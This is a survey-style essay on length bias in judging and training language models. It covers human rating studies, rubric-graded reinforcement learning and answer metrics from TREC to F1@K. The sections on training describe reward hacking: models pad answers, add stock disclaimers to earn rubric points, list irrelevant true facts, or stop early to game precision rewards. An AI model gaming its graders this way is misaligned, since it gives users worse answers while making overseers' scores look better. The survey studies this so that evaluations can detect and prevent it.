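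A preference for longer answers can be reasonable, because longer answers often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides an answer's quality into desirability, which covers properties that don't depend on length, such as consistency and the absence of toxic content, and information mass, the amount of information, which tends to grow with length. A judge who chooses a longer answer because it is more informative is responding to content, but that explanation doesn't apply when the answer was lengthened by copying and pasting its own text. In the paper's tests, the smaller of two Llama 3 models was more likely than the larger one to choose answers lengthened this way.

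That study examined model judges, but the distinction helps to interpret human ratings. If *PARIKSHA* is right about the gibberish, its raters were partly judging content, because they preferred length less when the extra words made no sense. The drop in the HelpSteer correlations is also consistent with raters valuing extra information less once an answer has enough. A fixed preference for length would more likely have produced similar slopes in both datasets.

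The reply is only partly convincing, because a reader may not need the extra information. A rater who rewards information would favor including the coronation at Reims in the France answer, although it does not help anyone find out who ruled in 1830. Paid raters may also tolerate such detail more than the people who ask the questions do, because raters are paid to read both answers in full, while a user wants to find the two names quickly. Leaderboards that rank models by users' votes avoid part of this problem, but their voters may also reward length.

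Unlike Soumik's test of model judges, none of these human studies held the facts constant and varied only the wording. They can show that people tend to choose longer answers, but not how much of that tendency would remain if the extra words were only padding.

### What longer answers do to readers

Experiments on readers measure effects that preference ratings miss. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether longer explanations make people more confident in an answer (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). They recruited 179 American participants for three versions of the experiment, using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

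The researchers varied the confidence expressed in the model's replies (low, medium or high) and the length of the explanation (long, short or none). The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for short ones. Replies without an explanation had about nine words, such as a statement that the model was somewhat sure the answer was B.

Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation was long than when it was short. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it did not. Short explanations also raised confidence compared with no explanation, with a Bayes factor above 100.

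Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.50. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78.

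The long explanations gave reasons that the short ones left out, so they were not strictly padding, but those reasons did not help participants spot errors. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to check the reasoning, and in the multiple-choice versions they adopted the model's answer 82% of the time. The researchers also chose questions on which the models were often unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were correct. Extra confidence would be misplaced less often in ordinary use, where more answers are right.

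Longer text also did not help people find errors in a small experiment by Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They gave 24 professionals 15 items from a critical thinking test, each with a GPT-5 explanation of 42 to 150 words. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion at the end of seven explanations. Participants judged whether each explanation was correct, and the researchers then sorted the explanations into three equal groups by length. The table shows the estimated probability of a correct judgment, with 95% confidence intervals.

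| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response was wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Response was right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Friedman and colleagues see a possible "sweet spot" at medium length. The evidence is thin because each length group contained only two or three wrong responses on average, so the pattern could appear if the medium-length errors were easier to spot. Longer responses also took longer to read, so the result could reflect fatigue or inattention rather than the amount of text. A better test, which the researchers recommend for future work, would show different people the same item at several lengths.

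*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured how persuasive a chatbot was for roughly 400 people while varying its warmth and how far it tailored answers to the user's situation. The average length of the answers a participant received did not predict how far they were persuaded. But length varied along with warmth and tailoring, so the result does not rule out an effect of length. The study was also about persuasion, whereas Steyvers and colleagues measured whether people think a factual answer is right.

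### One answer, several verdicts

Whether people prefer the shorter or longer answer can depend on what researchers ask them to judge. In the WebGPT ratings that Xu and colleagues reanalyzed, people judged the shorter answer more coherent in 62% of comparisons between human and model answers. When they judged overall usefulness, they preferred the longer answer slightly more than half the time. In the ASQA human study, the unedited passage beat its summary on comprehensiveness and fluency but not overall.

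Xu and colleagues recommend replacing a single overall rating with separate ratings for qualities such as completeness and ease of understanding. Separate ratings are only partly independent, though. In HelpSteer2, ratings for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94. Correctness probably makes an answer more helpful, but a rater who likes an answer may also rate it higher on every scale, which psychologists call a halo effect.

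Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, found evidence favoring overall comparisons. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three intended quality levels for each of 30 realistic legal tasks. Practicing lawyers then gave 1,539 scores using detailed rubrics and made 1,530 overall comparisons between pairs. The comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the rubric scores, and took less than half as long. When the researchers combined the judgments for each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics.

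These figures do not show how either method treats padding. Yang and colleagues created the quality levels by changing the prompt, which can alter an answer's length as well as its substance.

The rubrics gave points for structure, style and substance, and deducted points for irrelevant material and invented facts. If all three versions met most of the same criteria, few criteria were left to distinguish them, but a lawyer comparing whole documents could still notice which was better.

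The two France answers show how much the verdict can depend on the question. The verdicts in this table are predictions based on the guidelines and experiments above, since nobody has tested these answers on raters.

| What people are asked to do | Likely verdict on the 28-word and 109-word answers |
|---|---|
| Count the readings each answer resolves | Tie, because both name both kings |
| Check whether each claim is true | Tie |
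| Rate coherence under the HelpSteer3 rules | The short answer wins, because the long one digresses and repeats itself |
| Choose the better answer under the HelpSteer3 rules | The short answer wins |
| Choose the better answer without instructions | Uncertain, because some raters would value the extra history |
| Estimate the probability that each answer is right | The long answer may win, because longer explanations raise confidence |
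| Find out who was king on 5 July 1830 | Both give the right answer, but the long one takes more reading |

The confidence test would be the most misleading one if an answer contained a mistake. Suppose both answers wrongly said that Louis Philippe took the throne on 9 July. A reader who did not know the date might trust the longer answer more, because it also gives accurate details about a coronation and a sewing machine.

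## What happens when models are trained to include more facts

A scoring bias too small to change many rankings can still substantially change a model trained on that score. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model tends to write in whatever way most easily raises its score.

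A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the France rubric keeps only its points for the two kings (4 each) and the July Revolution (2), and a model writes eight answers. All eight name both kings, but only the two longest mention the revolution. Those two score 1.0 and the others 0.8, so training makes the two longest more likely, along with any digressions in them. GRPO normally divides the differences in score by their standard deviation, so training would favor the two longest just as strongly if the revolution were worth only 1 point. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises while the quality it is supposed to measure falls.

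Answers also got longer in earlier training on human preferences, in which a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will choose. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a small Llama model this way on WebGPT's ratings. Raters had chosen the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Training then lengthened the answers from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Model judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training with the reward model.

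### Errors by the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same problem in training with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but took no part in training. On the starting model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

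A model can gain undeserved points when the grader credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, or when the answer meets the criteria but is still worse because the rubric leaves out something important.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured grader error by checking the criteria that the grader had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel judges rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When GPT-4o-mini graded larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

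The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. Graders gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required claim without making it, or were on the right topic but missed the specific point. For example, if a criterion for the France question required both the date and cause of Charles X's abdication, a lenient grader might accept "he abdicated in August". All of these errors make it easier to earn credit by mentioning a subject than by explaining it.

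### Gaps in the rubric

The better grader reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

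| | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The science run with the same grader came closest to an even split, but the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric.

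Mahmoud and colleagues connect the decline to what the rubrics reward. They used a model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which give credit when an answer contains something, made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or other faults, made up 8.6%. During the medical run, answers went from meeting 27.6% of presence-based criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

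The largest gains were on criteria that are easy to meet, such as those for safety disclaimers, since a sentence advising the user to see a doctor fits almost any medical question. Answers met 25.6% of the disclaimer criteria before training and 60.4% after. For criteria that required a specific factual statement, the share met rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, a factor of 2.8, which matches the growth reported for the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, answers grew by a factor of 4.1. When the researchers followed the same prompts through training, they found a correlation of 0.53 between length and the share of presence-based criteria met, and no correlation for absence-based criteria. Answers that met more presence-based criteria also contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that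 were incorrect was no higher. This suggests that answers gained errors mainly by making more claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these links are correlational and that their judges are models. They also trained only once in each setting. They compared the panel with medical and science experts, but only on whether answers met individual criteria, not on which answer was better overall.

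That gap matters because the preference for the original model depends partly on the judges' instructions. When the panel judged without the rubric, its instructions told it to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. In a later study, *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), different instructions reversed the judges' preference. The study tested a model whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, nearly three times the length of the starting model's. That model beat the starting model in 20.7% of comparisons under the instructions from the Mahmoud study and in 88.6% under a different set. The 78.4% figure therefore describes the preference of judges who were told to value accuracy and concision, and no human raters have confirmed it.

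The trained model's ratings fell less on HealthBench's prompts, where conciseness dropped by 1.38 and the overall rating by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the milder effects fit HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight. But the model was not trained on those rubrics, and the judges did not use them for these ratings, so the smaller drop probably comes from the prompts.

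### Whether penalties or shorter answers solve the problem

In experiments with the same starting model and medical prompts, Ryu and colleagues found that adding penalties to rubrics with too few criteria about what to avoid helped only slightly. Training on coverage alone lengthened answers from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and a GPT-5.4 judge preferred them to the starting model's only 3.1% of the time. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric, requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Answers still averaged 8,457 characters and won only 4.3% of the time. Giving more weight to the existing absence-based criteria produced answers that averaged 9,106 characters and won 8.5% of the time.

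This is likely because necessity is judged yes or no, so only the first digression lowers the score. The penalty in the France rubric works the same way.

Another remedy is to limit length directly, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested on Qwen3-4B, a more recent small model. Rubric training raised the model's coverage on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1 and made its answers about four times as long. Its score on separate criteria, which physicians had agreed on and which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, such as stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in other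 text.

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter, but they still scored only 27.1 on the physicians' criteria. The shorter answers still lacked what the user needed, so they were not concise.

The researchers attribute the problem mainly to adding up criteria separately. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as the correct decision about emergency care, and it is much easier to write. To test this incentive before training, they edited 300 of the model's answers. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about one point.

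Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. The paper's full method, which also gives each group a condition that cancels its points, reached 36.8. Both scores are well below the model's 54.1 before this training, and answers under the full method still averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000.

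The effect also varies by subject. With ordinary rubric training, the comparable score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The science result depends on the judge. Without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 90.3% of science comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 1.2%.

### When rubric training makes answers shorter

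Training on rubrics does not always lengthen answers. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed physicians' rubrics from HealthBench into 29 reusable criteria and had a model choose the relevant ones for each prompt, between 11 and 12 on average. Training Qwen3 models on these criteria shortened the average answer from 683 tokens to 364. Training on the physicians' original rubrics shortened it to 425, and training on five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, shortened it to 601. Models trained on the 29 criteria also scored higher on the physicians' rubrics than models trained on the five general ones, so their shorter answers were not simply less complete.

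The criteria may partly explain the shorter answers. Under one, a response should not be long, redundant or verbose, and another forbids clinical information that the user did not supply. But the rule against verbosity cannot be the whole explanation. It would count for only about a twelfth of the reward on a typical prompt, and similar general criteria barely shortened answers for Ryu and colleagues. The physicians' original rubrics also produced much shorter answers without the reusable rule.

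The prompts probably mattered more. They came from HealthBench's tasks on clinical data, which include writing up medical notes. In one example, the user described a child's ear infection and asked for the details in a standard clinical format. The original model added examination findings that the user had not reported, along with advice about pain relief and warning signs. The trained model rearranged the user's facts into a few lines and scored 0.82, compared with −0.25 for the original. In a task like this, unlike an open medical question, the user's text limits what belongs in the answer, so extra material is likely to break a criterion.

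Yang and colleagues also put the rubric in the model's instructions during training, so it could read what to include and what to leave out. The model in the Mahmoud study saw only the user's question, so it could gain by covering everything that might be on the rubric, whereas a model that has read the rubric can cover just the listed points. Mahmoud and colleagues provide some evidence of how much seeing the rubric helps. When they showed their untrained model the medical rubrics, its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75. When the model couldn't see the rubrics, training it with GPT-4o-mini as the grader never raised the score above 0.38.

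The starting model is a weaker explanation. *Health-SCORE* used Qwen3 models and the Mahmoud study used Qwen2.5, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also used Qwen3 and its answers grew about fourfold. That comparison is imperfect because the Qwen3 models in *Health-SCORE* reasoned before answering and the others did not. *Health-SCORE* also used far fewer prompts. HealthBench has only 477 examples of clinical data tasks, compared with more than 12,000 medical prompts in the Mahmoud study. Less training could limit growth but would not explain why answers shrank by almost half. Training one model on one set of prompts, with and without the rubric in view, would help separate these explanations.

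*Autorubric* (2026) found a similar reduction in length outside medicine. It used 402 prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, each with an average of seven or eight criteria written by experts. On 81 prompts held back from training, average length fell from 1,097 tokens to 733, and the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30. Here too, extra text can easily violate the user's instructions.

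A model that gives shorter answers may still be reward hacking. Yang and colleagues warn that it could learn stock phrases or focus on whatever the grader detects most easily.

### Separate rewards for precision, detail and relevance

Training for factual accuracy starts from the opposite problem, because factual precision rewards a model for leaving out anything uncertain. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward with three parts. A program called VeriScore divides an answer into claims and checks them against Google results. If F of the T claims have support, then

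reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

The first part measures precision. The second rewards detail, using a logarithm so that each additional supported claim adds less. In the third, R is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer over a reference model's and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant and useful. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance.

A model can exploit each part of the reward when it is used alone. Under the precision term, a model can raise its reward by stopping early. An answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 0.90, while an answer with 50 claims, 45 of them supported, scores 0.88 although it contains five times as many supported facts.

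Rewarding a model for detail encourages longer answers but doesn't keep them on the subject. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was high in both precision and detail but told the reader almost nothing about Wildes.

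A reward for relevance alone would not check whether the facts are right. Even strong models are unreliable judges of whether a long answer is true, so a fluent answer with invented details could score well. If the judge favored longer answers, padding could also raise the score.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of these rewards. The table gives averages over six sets of factual prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

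| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

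The model with the highest precision was also the one GPT-4o preferred least often. Trained with rewards for precision and detail, it filled its answers with true general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding a relevance reward to the precision reward lowered precision by only 1.6 points and raised the preference rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. This version, the researchers' main model, was preferred most often and had no reward for detail.

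Padding returned when λ was 0.1. At that weight, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, as much as a seven-percentage-point gain in precision, compared with 0.007 when λ is 0.01.

Under the reward for precision alone, the number of claims per answer fell from about 46 to 40, although more of them had support. Chen and colleagues also report that optimizing only for factuality taught a model to write much shorter and less detailed answers. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), answers also shrank sharply early in training when the reward depended only on whether claims had support. The paper adds a penalty for very short answers. In one set of its results, a reward for rubric coverage alone gave the highest coverage (0.546) and the lowest support for claims (0.097). Combining the two rewards gave 0.480 for coverage and 0.258 for support.

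All-or-nothing rewards favor short answers even more. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes one that penalizes an answer if anything in it contradicts the evidence. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has an 82% chance of avoiding the penalty, while one with 50 has a 36% chance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guards against overly long answers by adding a length penalty and a general quality reward to its checklist of facts.

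All of the results from Chen and colleagues come from automated judgments, and the preference rate of 54.4% is only slightly better than even. Their measure of detail also differs from coverage, because it counts any supported claim, whether or not the reader needs it. An answer that named Charles X and gave ten true facts about his coronation would score higher on detail than one that only named both kings.

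Ryu and colleagues instead used a reward that combines coverage of the rubric's required facts with precision, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two. A grader decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to criteria, and sentences that serve the same criterion split its credit. In the longer France answer, the closing summary would share credit with the sentences it repeats, and the sentence about the sewing machine would earn none. Unlike a single yes-or-no criterion, this reward falls with each additional unnecessary sentence.

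With this reward, answers averaged 3,533 characters and beat the starting model's 68.0% of the time. Coverage was 32.5%, slightly below the 35.7% reached with the coverage-only reward. When the researchers gave coverage somewhat more weight, it rose to 35.8%, and answers were still less than half as long as with the coverage-only reward.

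## Scores that weigh facts against words

Ryu and colleagues could penalize each unnecessary sentence because a grader decided which sentences were necessary. Two decades earlier, evaluators of question-answering systems wanted an easier way to penalize excess text, so they counted characters. More recent scores for language models count claims. Like DR, these formulas weigh content against quantity, but they don't compare an answer's wording with a reference.

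### Definition questions at TREC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a series of evaluations called the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). In 2003 its question-answering track included definition questions, which ask for the important facts about a person or thing, such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" Systems usually answered with passages copied from news articles, and TREC set no limit on the length of answers.

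For each question, an assessor read all the systems' answers and listed the facts worth including, called nuggets. The assessor marked a nugget "vital" if a good definition had to include it and "okay" if it was acceptable but optional. *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) reproduces the list for "What is the Cassini space probe?", which has eight vital nuggets and eight okay ones. The probe's seven-year journey is among the vital nuggets, and the protests over its plutonium are among the okay ones.

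The method came from a small pilot. Voorhees explains in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* that recall alone would not work, because a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire document collection. Ordinary precision would not work either, because assessors found it too hard to count every fact in an answer. For example, one answer about the actor Christopher Reeve said that he "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", which could be one fact or several. The pilot therefore used length as a rough substitute for the number of facts.

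Suppose an answer contains r of the V vital nuggets and a of the okay ones, and is l characters long, not counting spaces. Then

recall R = r / V

allowance A = 100 × (r + a)

precision P = 1 if l is no more than A, and A / l otherwise

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, gives the allowance as 100 characters per nugget, vital or not, and β as 3 for that year. Lin and Demner-Fushman give β as 5 for 2003.

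For the France question, suppose the two kings are vital nuggets and the July Revolution is an okay nugget. The 28-word answer and the 109-word answer both contain all three nuggets, so each has an allowance of 300 characters. The shorter answer has 127 characters, which is within the allowance, so its precision is 1. The longer one has 489, so its precision is 300/489, or 0.61. The table compares them with the reply "Charles X", which has full precision but half the recall. The last column shows how long a complete answer would have to be to score as low as "Charles X".

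| β | Concise answer | Padded answer | "Charles X" | Length at which a complete answer scores no better than "Charles X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 7,800 characters |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 3,000 characters |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 600 characters |

The formula ranks the answers correctly, but with β at 5 it barely penalizes the padding. A complete answer of about 1,700 words would score the same as one that leaves out a king.

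The allowance also permits some padding without lowering the score. The concise answer uses only 127 of its 300 characters, so it could include the 93-character sentence about the sewing machine and still score 1.00. Unneeded detail can even raise the score if it matches an okay nugget. If the assessor had listed the coronation at Reims as okay, the 96-character sentence about it would add 100 characters to the allowance, and the padded answer would score higher with that sentence than without it.

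### How the recall weight changed the rankings

Voorhees calls the β value of 5 arbitrary, but the pilot gave it some support. Assessors in the pilot also gave each answer an overall mark, based mainly on content. They gave the highest marks to two verbose systems, whose answers averaged 936 and 1,121 characters, and the lowest to two systems whose answers averaged 85 and 34. With β at 5, the formula also ranked the two verbose systems highest and the two very short ones lowest. At lower values of β, a terse system that averaged 165 characters ranked first. With only eight sets of answers to 25 questions, the pilot was too small to determine the right value.

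The main evaluation in 2003 suggested that 5 was too high. BBN Technologies had the best system, which Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel compare with a much simpler baseline in *TREC2003 QA at BBN*. The baseline copied sentences that mentioned the subject of the question, skipped any in which more than 70% of the words had already appeared, and stopped at about 4,000 characters. It scored 0.49, higher than every other system except BBN's three entries, which scored 0.52 to 0.56.

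Xu and colleagues suggest that the long answers may have "fooled" the score, although the other systems may just have been weak. The formula makes the first explanation plausible. A 4,000-character answer that contains eight nuggets, including all the vital ones, has a precision of only 0.20, but it would still score 0.87 with β = 5, compared with 0.33 with β = 1. BBN also had little to gain from trimming its answers. Perfect precision would have raised its best score from 0.555 to 0.614, while perfect recall would have raised it to 0.797.

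In *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*, Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004) recalculated the results with different values of β, which sets how heavily the score favors recall. BBN's best entry averaged 2,059 characters per answer, while their own averaged 620 and scored 0.309. With β at 1, the two scored almost the same, and their system was clearly better than the baseline. They argue that no single β suits everyone, because a student writing a term paper wants high recall and someone reading on a handheld device does not. TREC lowered β from 5 to 3 in 2004, after its organizers concluded that 5 favored recall too heavily.

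Even a well-chosen weight may have little effect if the judgments are noisy. Hildebrandt and colleagues submitted the same answers three times, and the one about Alger Hiss scored 0.671 once and zero twice. Voorhees reports that two systems had to differ by 0.1 over 50 questions for the difference to be reliable. With β at 3, the padded France answer loses only 0.06, so a system that padded every answer this much might not rank reliably below a concise one.

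### Charging for the time it takes to reach a fact

The TREC formula ignores where the facts appear in an answer. A reader who wants to know who was king is better off if the answer names him before a paragraph about sewing machines, because the reader can then skip that paragraph.

*Overview of NTCIR-9 1CLICK* (Sakai, Kato and Song, 2011) describes the One Click task at NTCIR, a Japanese series of evaluations similar to TREC. In this task, a search engine replies with a single short text instead of a list of links. The text should present the most important facts first and take as little time to read as possible.

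The task's main score, the S-measure, discounts each nugget by the number of characters a reader must get through to reach the end of it:

S = Σ w × max(0, L − position) ÷ (the same sum for an ideal answer)

Here w is the nugget's weight and L is the reader's patience, measured in characters. A nugget that appears after L characters earns nothing. The organizers set L to 500 characters, about a minute of reading in Japanese. The ideal answer lists only the shortest string that conveys each nugget, with the most important nuggets first. For the birth date of the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka, that string is "1928.11.03".

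In the France question, each king has a weight of 2 and the July Revolution a weight of 1, and L stays at 500 characters, or about 110 English words. In the concise answer, the kings' names end at characters 32 and 104, and the mention of the revolution ends at 89. In the padded answer, the names end at 106 and 360, and the revolution at 252. The concise answer scores 0.89 and the padded one 0.55, a much wider gap than under the TREC formula.

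The S-measure has the opposite weakness, because it does not penalize text after the last nugget. In *One Click One Revisited*, Sakai and Kato correct for this with a second measure, T, which is the total length of the shortest strings divided by the length of the answer. They combine S and T in an F score called S♯, which gives much more weight to S. The table shows how the position of the extra text affects the scores. It uses β = 3 for TREC and β = 10 for S♯, one of the values that Sakai and Kato tried.

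| Answer | TREC F | S | S♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Concise, then the sewing machine sentence | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| The sewing machine sentence, then concise | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Concise, then 1,000 irrelevant characters | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Padded (109 words) | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Of the three scores, only S♯ drops in every padded version. It also avoids the flat 100-character allowance, which is too long for a date and may be too short for a fact that needs explaining.

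One of Sakai and Kato's examples shows that S alone can fail to penalize surplus text. Two systems listed the three duties of a Japanese citizen near the start of their answers and scored almost the same on S, 0.977 and 0.988. Their T scores were 0.014 and 0.400, because the lower-scoring answer was almost entirely surplus text.

The choice of L matters in the same way as the choice of β. For a query about a holiday resort, a Kyoto University system found four nuggets and a Microsoft system found three, but Microsoft's came earlier. Microsoft led by 0.332 to 0.200 with L at 500, and by 0.528 to 0.120 with L at 250. The shorter limit also reversed the overall ranking of some of the two teams' systems.

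Discounting nuggets by position can penalize helpful explanations in answers to ambiguous questions. The concise France answer opens with "France had two kings in 1830", which explains why two names follow. That sentence pushes every nugget back 24 characters, so deleting it would raise S from 0.89 to 0.94. Unless the explanation counts as a nugget, the S-measure rewards the bare lists that Stelmakh and colleagues wanted to avoid.

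### Counting claims instead of characters

Language models made it practical to split a whole answer into separate facts, which TREC's assessors could not do. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines a score of the same name that measures factual precision, the share of these facts that a source such as Wikipedia supports. The score is averaged over the prompts that a model answers, so refusals do not count. Min and colleagues note that a model can score higher by refusing more often or by stating fewer facts.

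An evaluator could close this loophole by lowering the score of any answer with too few facts, much as *From Refuse to Richness* does for very short answers during training. This penalty applies only to answers below the minimum, so it discourages brevity but not padding. An answer with one necessary fact would lose points unless it included enough others, even if the reader did not need them.

FActScore's treatment of irrelevant facts depends on whether people or a program checks them. Min and colleagues had people label the facts in biographies from three systems as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. The published percentages show that irrelevant facts counted toward the total, so they lowered the score as much as errors did. PerplexityAI, which often copied unrelated search results, scored 71.5%, but would have scored about 85% without the irrelevant facts. A program that checks only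 for support would not lower the score for an irrelevant fact if its source confirmed that fact.

More facts did not mean lower precision in that comparison. PerplexityAI stated the most facts per biography (41) and had the highest precision, while InstructGPT stated the fewest (26) and had the lowest (42.5%). But the systems also differed in ability, and only PerplexityAI searched the web. Zhao and colleagues found that when one model writes at several lengths, precision falls as the answers get longer. They recommend scoring coverage as well as precision.

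F1@K is one such score. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with SAFE, a program that checks claims using Google searches. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted the formula for the VeriScore program, which Chen and colleagues later used in training. If an answer makes N claims and S of them have support, then

precision P = S / N

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

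and the score is zero if no claim has support. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes K as the number of supported facts that a user wants. Up to K, each additional supported fact raises recall. Beyond K, recall stays at 1.

The next table scores three invented answers under two values of K. Their precision falls slightly with length, from 95% to 90%.

| Supported facts | All claims | F1@K with K = 20 | F1@K with K = 120 |
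|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 65 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 120 | 133 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When K is 20, the shortest answer scores highest, and when K is 120, the longest scores highest by a wide margin. F1@K penalizes having too few facts much more than having too many. With K at 120, an answer with a sixth of the desired facts loses most of its score, but with K at 20, an answer with six times the desired number loses only 0.03. That loss comes from unsupported claims, because F1@K stops rewarding length at K but does not penalize true facts beyond it. If every claim were supported, all three answers would score 1.00 with K at 20.

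Song and colleagues set K for each type of prompt to the median number of facts that the tested models produced. The target therefore reflects how much models write, which may differ from how much readers want. If the median rose from 40 to 80 because newer models were wordier, the score for the same answer with 40 facts, all supported, would fall from 1.00 to 0.67.

Recall in F1@K, like the detail reward that Chen and colleagues tested, doesn't depend on what the facts are about, so an answer could reach K supported facts without naming Louis Philippe. VeriScore would probably count the claim about the sewing machine's patent as supported too, because it uses the claim itself as the search query.

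Text that makes no checkable claim is not counted. VeriScore skips opinions, advice and fiction so that a model does not lose points for content nobody could verify. GPT-4's short stories, the longest responses Song and colleagues tested, had only 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence. Skipping such text is sensible for fiction, but it means that paragraphs of vague introduction would not affect the score.

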